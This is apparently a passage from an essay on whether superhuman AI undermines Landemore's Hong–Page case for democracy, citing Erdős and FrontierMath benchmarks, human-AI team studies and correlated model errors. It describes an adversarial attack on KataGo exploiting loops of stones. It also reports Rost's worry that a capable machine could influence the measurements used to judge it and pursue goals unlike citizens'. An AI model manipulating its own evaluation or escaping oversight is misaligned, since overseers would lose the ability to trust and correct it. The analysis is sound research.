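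In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 of Erdős's open problems. Bloom, who maintains a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. The systems had to prove or disprove each problem's claim in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68.

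That figure is already out of date as a measure of what is possible. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The two counts are not comparable, because the larger one includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, on any budget. Still, some problems that went unsolved at $300 in August had been solved two months later. The mathematician Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

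The Difficulty condition therefore still holds for the best machines, by a wide margin on this set. The 3% doesn't measure ability in Hong and Page's sense, however, because Bloom picked problems that no one had been able to solve, so the score doesn't indicate how often a machine fails on ordinary ones.

For the same reason, the benchmark doesn't show whether people can improve on the machines. In August, no person had solved any of the 68 problems either. In the model's terms, people and machines shared these sticking points, as they would if the machines dominated the people.

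### A blind spot in Go

Go provides much better evidence that people can see what a superhuman machine misses. Wang and his colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could try out positions on KataGo's neural network any number of times, and it learned from its own moves in their games.

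The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. That worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. The researchers blocked this tactic and trained a new adversary, which made KataGo lose a large group of stones connected in a loop. The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

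The adversary plays Go so badly that most amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts also learned to use its method against several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Carrying out the attack took an expert, but far weaker players avoid the mistake it exploits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) says that amateurs easily learn to recognise the loops and that novices are easily taught to defend against the attack.

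Tseng and colleagues then examined three ways of repairing the weakness.

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the loops to its training. The updated program coped with the original adversary, but in May 2024 it still lost 56% of its games to a newly trained one, even when it searched 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers ran a nine-round arms race, in which they alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and trained a new adversary against KataGo. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defence, beat the final version in 81% of games at a lower search setting.
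- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network. It was vulnerable too.

Most of the successful new attacks again used loops, but varied their size or the stones inside them. Human players find these variants about equally easy to handle. KataGo learned to counter each variant it trained on, then failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Because its opponent has the same strength and way of reasoning, the program may never face play that exposes the flaws in that reasoning.

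KataGo was far better at Go than ordinary players, but it did not dominate them, because many of them could have improved on its moves in the positions where it failed. Using another program would not necessarily have helped, since *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, lists five other superhuman programs with the same weakness.

This was hard to predict from KataGo's overall strength, because ability is an average over starting points. Loops barely affect that average if they rarely decide ordinary games, but an opponent who knows about them can steer every game towards one. A machine's ε can therefore be tiny in normal use and very large against someone who wants it to fail.

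A program found the flaw, using up to 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo, though people could recognise the mistake once they saw it. This suggests that people who could correct a machine's mistakes may not know where to look for them.

### People and engines in chess

Chess has a longer record of people working with machines that outperform them. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to people, programs and teams of both, known as centaurs. In a centaur, the person and the program analysed positions together and the person chose the move. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, although the best programs were already superhuman.

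The most famous result came in 2005, when two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a freestyle chess tournament with the help of three computers, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported. They beat teams of strong grandmasters. The Hydra programs ran on far better hardware, but ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* says that they failed to get through the main tournament.

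This shows that people could still improve on chess programs in 2005, but the two amateurs probably did not do it by finding better moves. With ratings of 1685 and 1398, they were much weaker than the grandmasters they defeated. Centaur players said it was important to know the program's relative strengths and weaknesses. That skill would not help in Hong and Page's model, because every solver can see which of two solutions is better. In chess, nobody knows for certain which of two moves is better until much later, so someone has to judge which person or program to trust.

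Shoresh and Loewenstein studied this judgement with simulated teams. One member, Maia, imitates strong human club players. The other, Leela, learned only by playing against itself. When they recommended different moves, a "manager" chose between them. The researchers tested several managers over 1,000 games against another program, counting a draw as half a win.

| Player or manager | Score when Maia and Leela were about equal |
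|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team with a chess engine as manager | 48% to 50% |
| Team with a manager trained to predict which member to trust | 54% |
| Team with a manager that could simulate how the game would continue | 80% |

The trained manager saw only the position, not the recommended moves. It still did better than a manager that was a chess engine far stronger than either member. Making that engine stronger helped very little, possibly because a strong manager approves moves that only a strong player could follow up.

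The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions. Both the engine and the trained manager still improved on Leela alone in the least unequal team, but neither did in the two more unequal teams. The manager that could simulate the rest of the game still benefited considerably from Maia, though it used few of Maia's moves.

The simulation shows that a team can fail to beat its stronger member even though the weaker one sometimes has the better move. It does not show that weak partners always have something to offer a strong one. A manager that can see how the game will continue could benefit from almost any second suggestion, including a lucky one, but no real manager has that foresight.

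Correspondence chess players may use engines, and Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, says he used to win by finding ideas that the engines could not. In one game, he played a rook move in a position for which a specialist book gave only castling. Engines of the time also favoured castling, although it leads to a draw. His move led to a won endgame that was too far ahead for them to calculate.

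Strong correspondence chess tournaments now regularly end without a single win. Edwards took his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. He thinks people's main remaining hope is to manoeuvre over dozens of moves in blocked positions, where a plan may still be too long for an engine, but his own example of such a game ended in a draw.

These draws show that the advantage a skilled person could once gain over another engine user has almost disappeared. They do not prove that people have nothing left to contribute. If chess is a draw with good play, as many players believe, two engines that never make a losing mistake will always draw, and no partner could improve on that. But the results would be the same if the engines still made mistakes that nobody could find. The tournaments also don't compare a team with an engine alone, since both sides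 have engines.

### Experiments with people and AI

Researchers have made the direct comparison in many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

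On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The second result depended on which was better. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

In one of the experiments, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On another task in the same experiment, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they managed only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. In the chess simulations, though, when Maia and Leela were about equal, a manager that had never been taught to play chess chose between them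 better than a strong engine did.

In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. The losses therefore show that people did not improve on a better machine when they worked this way, but not whether they could under a different arrangement.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, which gave 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the two did better alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

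The update confirms the overall pattern with almost entirely new studies, but it is weaker evidence on the split between cases where the person was better alone and cases where the AI was. It discusses that split only for the gain over people, which was larger when the AI was stronger. The researchers also checked their automated process on only 30 papers at each stage.

### Knowing when to overrule the machine

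*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) helps explain why a better machine is harder to help. It sorts yes-or-no decisions by whether the person, the machine and the team were right. If the team always keeps an answer on which the person and the machine agree, the paper's definitions imply that the team beats the machine only when the person overrules it correctly more often than wrongly.

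The table applies this to the two tasks above and to a hypothetical machine that is right 99% of the time. The calculation assumes that the person's errors are independent of the machine's and that every answer is either right or wrong.

| Task | Machine right | Person right | Cases per 1,000 where only the person is right | Cases per 1,000 where only the machine is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 219 | 139 |
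| Hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | about 149 | about 329 |
| Invented example | 99% | 60% | 6 | 396 |

On these assumptions, people could have raised the score on hotel reviews from 73% to about 88% by overruling the AI only when they were right. In the invented example, the person disagrees with the machine 402 times and is right in six of those cases. She improves on the machine only if she is more than 66 times as likely to overrule it when she is right as when she is wrong.

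In Hong and Page's model, the group would accept her six corrections and ignore her 396 mistakes. That is realistic for a proof in Lean, which a computer can check, but much less so for a medical diagnosis or a tax reform.

Knowing the machine's overall record doesn't solve the problem. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng and others that a rule based only on the two partners' overall accuracy generally cannot make the team better than both of them. This is also called a no-free-lunch theorem, but it is separate from Wolpert and Macready's. The person needs some sign that this particular case is one the machine gets wrong, such as a loop of stones on a Go board.

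People can also err by deferring too much. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which a machine's large advantage discourages people from correcting it. People then avoid making mistaken corrections, but they also miss the six useful ones. There may be fewer than six, because people and machines often learn from the same material. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that their judgements may be correlated when both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions.

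Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than having a person make every final decision. In the 2026 update, human-AI combinations did better relative to the stronger partner when each handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

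## Copies and variants of one machine

In Hong and Page's proof, the best group is weak because it consists of copies of one solver, which all get stuck in the same places. A thousand copies do no better than one, while the random group improves as it grows.

Romaniega quotes Landemore as calling it amazing that a random group of people who think differently should do better than "a bunch of Einsteins". He replies that the theorem assumes from the start that a bunch of Einsteins is no better than one, so this isn't a finding. Using a kind of thought experiment common in Brennan's work, he imagines a magic wand that could produce either one Terence Tao or a hundred of them to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Most people would ask for the hundred, but under the theorem's assumptions the other 99 would contribute nothing.

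Romaniega suggests two more realistic assumptions. A solver might improve on its own answer if it had more time, or if a copy took over where it left off. Copies might also divide the work and combine their findings. In either case, the theorem no longer guarantees that a random group can beat the copies.

Hong and Page have a partial defence. In their model, φ(x) is where a search ends after the solver has tried everything it knows, so more time would not change the result. A hundred Taos would get to the same place as one, only sooner. But this defence assumes that a solver does the same thing on every attempt and that all the copies have the same task. On the ring of random values, for example, a solver that checks the next 100 positions reaches a value of about 99.0. If ten copies each took a different block of 100, they would cover the next 1,000 positions and reach about 99.9.

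Anyone with access to an AI system can run many copies of it, which is impossible with a person such as Terence Tao. Researchers can therefore test whether copies help.

### What repeated attempts add

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In the theorem's terms, each run is a solver and the language model is a pool of solvers. A thousand runs are therefore more like a random group than like a thousand copies of φ₁. If each run independently has some chance of improving on a solution, enough runs will almost certainly improve on it, as a large enough random group does in the proof, but more runs don't help if that chance is zero.

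*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an early large test, found both cases. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct tried to repair real software faults, and automatic tests could check the repairs. It solved 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each, and 56% at least once with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43%. On a set of competitive programming problems, however, none of eight small models from the Pythia family solved anything in 10,000 attempts per problem.

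Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes a similar test with GPT-5. The researchers ran it 32 times on 290 difficult mathematics problems and counted how many it solved at least once. The last column below shows the calculated results if GPT-5 had the same 29% chance of solving each problem in every run.

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | If every problem had a 29% chance |
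|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 46% | nearly 100% |

The middle column would stay at 29% if copies added nothing, but it rises, so the assumption is false for GPT-5. The gains soon shrink because the runs tend to fail on the same problems. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. A hundred failures on a problem can't rule out a very small chance of success, but in practice all the runs got stuck on these ten.

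GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, also gained from further attempts at the Erdős problems. It solved two of the 68 in the official test. When Epoch AI made more attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, the total rose to five. The model solved two of the three additional problems in only one of three attempts each, and the other in two of four. Another 172 attempts, spread over most of the remaining problems, all failed. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than the official limit of $300, so longer searches may explain more of the gain than repetition does. A search that stops because it reaches its spending limit hasn't finished in Hong and Page's sense.

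A better model can also matter more than extra attempts. When GPT-5.4 was new, Epoch AI ran it ten times on FrontierMath Tier 4, and one run solved a problem that no model had solved before. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, all runs of all models up to then had solved only 20 of the 48 problems. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of a version of the set with faulty problems corrected. The corrections may account for some of that jump, but most of it probably comes from a more able solver getting past points where every earlier one got stuck.

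### Finding an answer and recognising it

These counts give a model credit if any of its attempts is right, but someone who wants to use the answer also has to know which attempt that was. Brown and colleagues call producing a right answer coverage and identifying it precision. In their tests on a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the right answer at least once for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers then tried to pick out one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

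So for nearly every problem, the right answer was among the 10,000 attempts, but for more than half of the problems the selection methods missed it. Voting cannot fix this when a wrong answer comes up more often than the right one, because more attempts only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

*When Agents Disagree* (2026) criticises Hong and Page for needing an effective way to combine solvers' work without specifying what makes it effective. Their model does specify this, since every solver sees the value of every solution it considers. But few political problems come with a score for each solution, so 10,000 machine-written tax reforms might include an excellent one that nobody picks. An assembly of citizens has the same difficulty with its own proposals, so this doesn't favour either the machine or the assembly.

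### Models that make the same mistakes

If runs of one model share blind spots, adding models from other companies should help to the extent that those models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong on the smaller leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

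Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct one excellent machine with another. However, models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are tempting. People who got the question wrong might well have picked them too.

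*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. The correlation was about the same without the questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. For comparison, the paper cites earlier research that put the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into an effective number of independent opinions. If N forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth

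N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2, and no number of models is worth more than 1.3. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1, and a large crowd is worth nearly five. On these figures a crowd of people has far more to add than a crowd of models. But the human correlations come from other forecasting exercises, and the questions themselves affect the result. When something unlikely happens, everyone who sensibly thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

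In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) apply the same formula to teams of language models. In their main experiment, up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered a question, then read one another's answers and revised their own twice. They measured variety as the number of equally common answers that would be as varied as the team's actual answers. On two sets of multiple-choice science and reasoning questions, this effective team size levelled off at about 1.2. On arithmetic word problems it levelled off at about 1.8, compared with about 6 when each copy reconsidered only its own answer, so reading one another's answers removed most of the variety.

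Variety in this sense includes different wrong answers, so less variety isn't always worse. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether each copy was right, extra copies soon stopped adding independent evidence on the arithmetic problems under every procedure. Of the changes they tried, only mixing different models raised the limit on independent evidence.

### Similar writing and similar ideas

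Models also resemble each other when they answer questions that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They scored the similarity of two responses with a program that turns texts into lists of numbers and compares them, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

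Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the sameness. They compared pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of those pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same sort of prose. Some real convergence remains, because the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. People have also long compared time to a river, and neither team has a usable set of human responses, so it is unknown whether people would converge less.

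Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether changing the instructions can produce more variety. They asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain prompt and five reworded versions. In one version they told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and in another they told it to work out what most models would write and then do something different. All five rewordings increased the measured spread of the responses, in some cases severalfold. Under the strongest ones, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The rewordings clearly changed how the models wrote, but it is less clear that they increased the number of different ideas.

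Hong and Page's argument depends more on the number of ideas than on the variety of wording, since two proposals can be worded quite differently and still get stuck at the same point.

### Mixed teams against copies

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well teams of small language models answered questions from seven standard tests. Adding identical members improved a team's results at first, but the gains then levelled off. Two different members could match or beat 16 identical ones.

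One of their experiments used the same three models in every team and varied only the personas, the characters the models were instructed to adopt. On school mathematics problems, 16 voters were right 89.7% of the time when they shared a persona and 92.1% when their personas differed. The gain was larger in debates among 12, from 77.8% to 87.3%. In debates between two, pairs with different personas did slightly worse than pairs with the same one. Varying the instructions can therefore produce some useful diversity without a new model, at least when the models are small and the questions have known answers.

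*The Interaction Tax* (2026) compares larger models on nine optimisation tasks. A team of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 0.349 on a scale where higher is better. Three copies of GPT-4o averaged 0.215, and three of Gemini 0.250. Each team of copies scored zero on at least one task, which the mixed team never did. Hong and Page would expect this pattern if the models get stuck in different places. But Claude's strength may account for part of the advantage. In separate runs on a circle-packing task, Claude scored 1.0 and GPT-4o scored 0.519.

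Other results favour copies. In *Mixture-of-Agents*, several models propose answers and another model combines them. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported better results with more, and more varied, proposers. But *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) compared mixed proposers with repeated samples from a single model, and found that samples from the best model for each task did better than the mix by 3.8% on average. Mixing had a small advantage in some cases where the models were about equally good and differed enough from each other.

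The two sets of results are compatible. A weaker model helps when it succeeds where the stronger one fails and the team can tell that it has. Otherwise its proposals mostly hinder the team. Users also have more reason to mix models when they don't know beforehand which one suits a task.

### Diversity without the public

The evidence so far indicates that diversity often helps machines and that they can produce some of it themselves. This creates a difficulty for Landemore. Hong and Page's reasoning supports having solvers that get stuck in different places, whether or not they are people. Landemore extends this reasoning to democracy by arguing that including everyone is the easiest way to obtain diversity. If a machine can obtain it more easily, the same reasoning favours a varied team of machines.

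The machine could even use people's own methods. A program that stored both cooks' arrangements of the spice rack, and checked the neighbouring jars in each, would find the nutmeg wherever it started, without either cook's help. Hiring the cooks as well would make the kitchen's staff more diverse, but it would not add any new way of searching.

Landemore's point that nobody knows beforehand which kinds of thinking politics will need is a good reason to keep many methods available, including some that look useless today. But it doesn't restore the advantage, because a machine's operators could do that too, by trying thousands of instructions, tools and models at random. Tools seem to be a promising source of variety. In Epoch AI's comparison of mathematics runs, 140 of the 165 problems that any model had solved were solved in at least two of the six batches. The main exception was ChatGPT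 Agent, the only system that could search the web, which solved 14 problems that no other batch had.

The argument fails if every variant of the machine gets stuck at the same solution and some person does not. No amount of diversity among the machines can help there, but that person can.

KataGo and other superhuman Go programs had trouble with loops of stones, a weakness that ordinary human players did not share. Measuring only how varied the programs were would not have revealed it. Language models' errors are highly correlated, which suggests that these models may also share weaknesses, perhaps because they learn from much the same text.

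People can also easily overestimate how well a machine can run human methods. A machine told to answer as a dairy farmer produces an approximation of how a dairy farmer thinks, which may leave out the farmer's unwritten knowledge. If she can explain that knowledge, the machine can add it to its methods. It stays missing if she can't put what she notices into words, or if nobody thinks to ask her. To show that the public still adds something to the search, a defender of democracy would have to show that people have such missing knowledge at the points where the machines get stuck, not just that they think differently from machines.

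## What remains of the case for democracy

Landemore's argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Including everyone gives a group the greatest possible cognitive diversity.
2. Under the conditions of the Hong–Page theorem, a diverse group finds better solutions than a group of the ablest solvers.
3. Most political problems meet those conditions.
4. Therefore, on most political problems, democracy is likely to decide better than any form of rule by the able.

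Premise 3 is the one that a superintelligent ruler can make false, because it depends on who is available to solve the problems. Premise 2 overstates the theorem, which compares a large random group with copies of the best solver, but no new solver can make the exact version false, since it is only a claim about what follows if the conditions hold. A perfect machine makes premise 3 false by violating the Difficulty condition, and an imperfect machine that dominates everyone does so by violating the Diversity condition. If a machine violates neither condition, premise 3 may still be true, but the crowd can then beat the machine by no more than ε.

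Landemore's claim is about most political problems, so to refute it, a machine would have to outperform everyone across much of politics, not only at setting interest rates. Some people already hope for something like this. Most writing on AI and democracy is about how to protect democracy, but Ognjen Arandjelović of the University of St Andrews argues that people should look for ways to use AI to replace it with something better.

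The machine also weakens Landemore's use of premise 1. *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, a conference draft by Landemore and Sakai (2024), acknowledges that neither Landemore nor Hong and Page have proved mathematically that numbers trump ability. In *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, Vandamme (2019) discusses a further difficulty, which he credits to José Luis Martí. If ability and diversity are what matter, a selection could leave out anyone who adds neither, though among people alone it is hard to tell who that is. Once a very able machine joins the pool, anyone who gets stuck wherever the machine does cannot improve on its answers, and that could be nearly everyone. The few who can improve on them need a chance to speak, but the theorem gives no reason why they, or anyone else, should have an equal vote.

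### A machine with the wrong goal

The theorem assumes that all solvers share the same value function, but a machine that is perfect by its own standards may choose solutions that are bad by the citizens' standards. This is a strong reason not to give a machine power on the basis of ability alone.

It doesn't rescue the theorem, because citizens also differ in what they value. According to a 2014 objection to Landemore, such differences can end a deliberation too early, which gives groups of experts an advantage. Romaniega's pool can illustrate this. When φ₁ and φ₂ share a value function, together they reach d from every start. In the table, they search as before and still agree that a is worst and d is best, but they disagree about b and c.

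| Start | Value to φ₁ | Value to φ₂ | φ₁ stops at | φ₂ stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | 1/4 | b | a |
| b | 3/4 | 1/2 | b | c |
| c | 1/2 | 3/4 | d | c |
| d | 1 | 1 | d | d |

Suppose the pair adopts a change only if both approve. From a, φ₁ proposes b and φ₂ accepts. φ₂ then proposes c, which φ₁ considers worse than b, so the search ends at b, where φ₁ would have ended alone. The pair has gained nothing from φ₂'s different way of searching and has missed a solution that both prefer.

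α, the machine that goes straight from a and b to d, never has to take the disputed step. When people disagree about values, a group's result depends more on how far its best member can get in one move and less on how well the members build on one another's ideas. Experts with similar values have fewer such disputes than a varied assembly does, and a machine that decides alone has none.

φ₁ could accept c provisionally to see where it leads. Here that would work, because φ₁ itself would then find d. But in general nobody knows beforehand which concession will pay off. A group with many disputes would have to keep track of a great many provisional paths, and one wrong choice could take it away from the best solution for good.

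Vandamme tries to defend democracy's decisions without assuming that everyone has the same goals. He proposes two standards that people can accept whatever their politics: rationality, which means choosing effective means to one's ends, and impartiality, which means not favouring some people over others for morally arbitrary reasons. He argues that even if a council of experts chose better means, equal inclusion and accountability to voters would reduce the risk of biased decisions.

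This argument doesn't need the Hong–Page theorem, and it applies to any machine whose goals are in doubt. It relies on the assumption that rulers are fallible and morally imperfect, and so need oversight. That assumption is sensible for human rulers and current AI systems, but a benevolent and perfect machine is an exception by definition. Vandamme concedes that a case for democracy based only on good decisions may not fully answer such hypothetical objections, though he considers them implausible in practice.

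Even a benevolent machine would have to find out what people want. Gibbons (2022), in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, describes an argument by María Pía Méndez that well-informed rulers with similar backgrounds would lack reliable information about the preferences of less informed citizens. A machine could fill that gap by asking everyone, perhaps more thoroughly than any parliament does. According to *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*, deliberations about people's interests ought to include them, even if they are not the best judges of those interests. A machine that consulted everyone might meet this requirement without giving anyone a vote, though votes would still be useful if the machine stopped consulting people.

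### Proposals that people cannot judge

In the theorem, solvers recognise a better solution as soon as they are shown it. Landemore and Sakai likewise say that the members of a deliberating group may be unable to find the best answer but know it when they see it. People might not recognise the best answer when a superintelligent machine shows it to them. For example, a very complex tax reform could be excellent or ruinous, and perhaps nobody could tell which.

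Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To test what happens without this assumption, he imagines a machine with generous safeguards. It has authority over one limited area, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. People can override it, its mandate must be renewed regularly, and it at least tries to do its job. He judges this arrangement against six requirements taken mostly from political theory, including legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination. He finds that it fails four of them for reasons that better engineering alone would not remove.

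Rost compares the machine with a central bank. Legislators can safely let central bankers set interest rates, despite knowing less about monetary policy, because they can compare inflation with its target, question the bankers and replace them. If the bankers explain themselves badly, the other checks still work. Rost argues that when a machine is far more capable than its overseers, all the checks fail together because they all depend on the overseers being able to judge how well the machine is doing, which they can't.

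Rost's conclusion partly follows from his definitions, since he calls a difference in ability "radical" when it is large enough to undermine the checks that work for existing institutions. It remains an open question whether an actual machine would be beyond people's judgement in this sense. Being much better at finding solutions wouldn't be enough to show that it was.

Rost distinguishes a machine whose reasoning people cannot inspect from one whose reasoning they could not follow even with full access. Better tools might solve the first problem but not the second. He expects a superintelligent machine to pose the second, because he thinks it would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people can follow. But people may not need to follow the reasoning to judge the answer, since finding an answer can be far harder than checking it, as with a proof in Lean or a timetable without clashes.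 Citizens might have no idea how a machine found a policy and still be able to see that it leaves everyone better off, which is all they need in Hong and Page's model. Rost's worry still applies to policies that are as hard to judge as to find, and many important policies may be like that.

When people cannot judge the machine's proposals, they have good reason to refuse it power. But the theorem also fails in that case, because citizens have to recognise each other's improvements too. To get from a to d, φ₁ and φ₂ have to make three moves. If they have a 90% chance of recognising each improvement, and get one chance at each, they reach d about 73% of the time. A machine that proposed d directly would do equally well if people recognised its proposal as an improvement 73% of the time.

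A defender of deliberation can fairly reply that small changes are easier to judge than large ones. People who have compared b with c and then c with d may understand d much better than people who first hear of it from a machine. The machine could also explain its plan in small steps, but this will persuade people at every stage only if each step is an improvement on its own, and some good policies work only as a whole.

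Rost also remarks that Landemore's argument assumes a "shared cognitive architecture", and that nobody has examined whether it extends to a different kind of mind. The kind of mind makes no difference within the model, because a solver is just a list of stopping points, and two minds that get stuck in the same places are the same solver. The kind of mind matters only if it stops people from recognising the machine's results, and then the model no longer describes the group.

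### Problems nobody has foreseen

Landemore has another reply, which applies even if the machine shares the citizens' goals and they can see how well it does. She calls political questions "a diverse, unpredictable set of difficult collective problems", and infers that nobody can say now who will be best at solving them. A machine that does best today may do worse than others on a problem that no one has imagined yet.

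Landemore and Sakai develop this reply by distinguishing risk from uncertainty. People facing risk know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as an insurer does with house fires, while people facing uncertainty don't. Landemore and Sakai review the models that replicate or modify Hong and Page's model, starting from 2,662 publications that cite the 2004 paper or Page's book on diversity. They conclude that experts are more reliable under risk, and that ordinary citizens should decide by default under uncertainty, with experts taking a larger part as uncertainty decreases.

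The simulations on the ring support half of this. Past success did not predict later success on a ring of random values, but it did on a smooth ring, where experts could win. However, the solver that checks the next 100 positions would keep its advantage on either kind of ring. If a machine is better because it can try more approaches than people can, the unpredictability of politics is no reason to expect its advantage to disappear.

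Landemore and Sakai's position also gives citizens a smaller role as forecasting improves. Whether a question involves risk or uncertainty depends partly on who is trying to answer it. A parliament may be unable to predict the spread of an epidemic that a machine with better data and models can predict fairly well. Each problem the machine makes predictable becomes one of risk, and on their account experts should have more power over such problems. They could reply that new uncertainty will keep appearing, including from the machine's own effects on society. That is plausible, but it is a forecast about how much of politics will remain unpredictable.

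A government would need a long record of the machine's decisions to justify trusting it. If the machine made 3,000 independent decisions without a failure, one could be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 decisions of the same kind. At 30 major decisions a year, collecting that record would take a century. The calculation also assumes that future problems resemble past ones, which Landemore doubts. A solver that has only started from easy places can look perfect, and an opponent may steer it towards hard ones, as KataGo's opponent did.

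But to prefer a machine to an assembly, people only need to show that it is better, not that it is nearly perfect. Suppose a country let both decide the same questions for some years, and hindsight eventually showed which was right in 100 cases where they disagreed. If the machine were right in 60 of them, that would be fairly good evidence in its favour, because two equally reliable decision-makers would produce a result at least that good for the machine only about 3% of the time. This comparison would take years instead of a century.

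Such a comparison is hard to carry out because a country can adopt only one of two conflicting policies and cannot observe what the other would have done. Rost considers a track record the most promising basis for a machine's authority. He takes the idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can then accept directions without understanding them, so long as they can judge the results. Rost thinks this judgment is difficult because the machine's decisions change the society in which people would measure its success, and because a sufficiently clever machine could influence the measurements. He suggests restricting machines to areas where people can assess the outcomes independently. In those areas, it would help to run trials comparing towns that follow the machine's advice with similar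 towns that do not, but no one can run such a trial on a country's decision to go to war.

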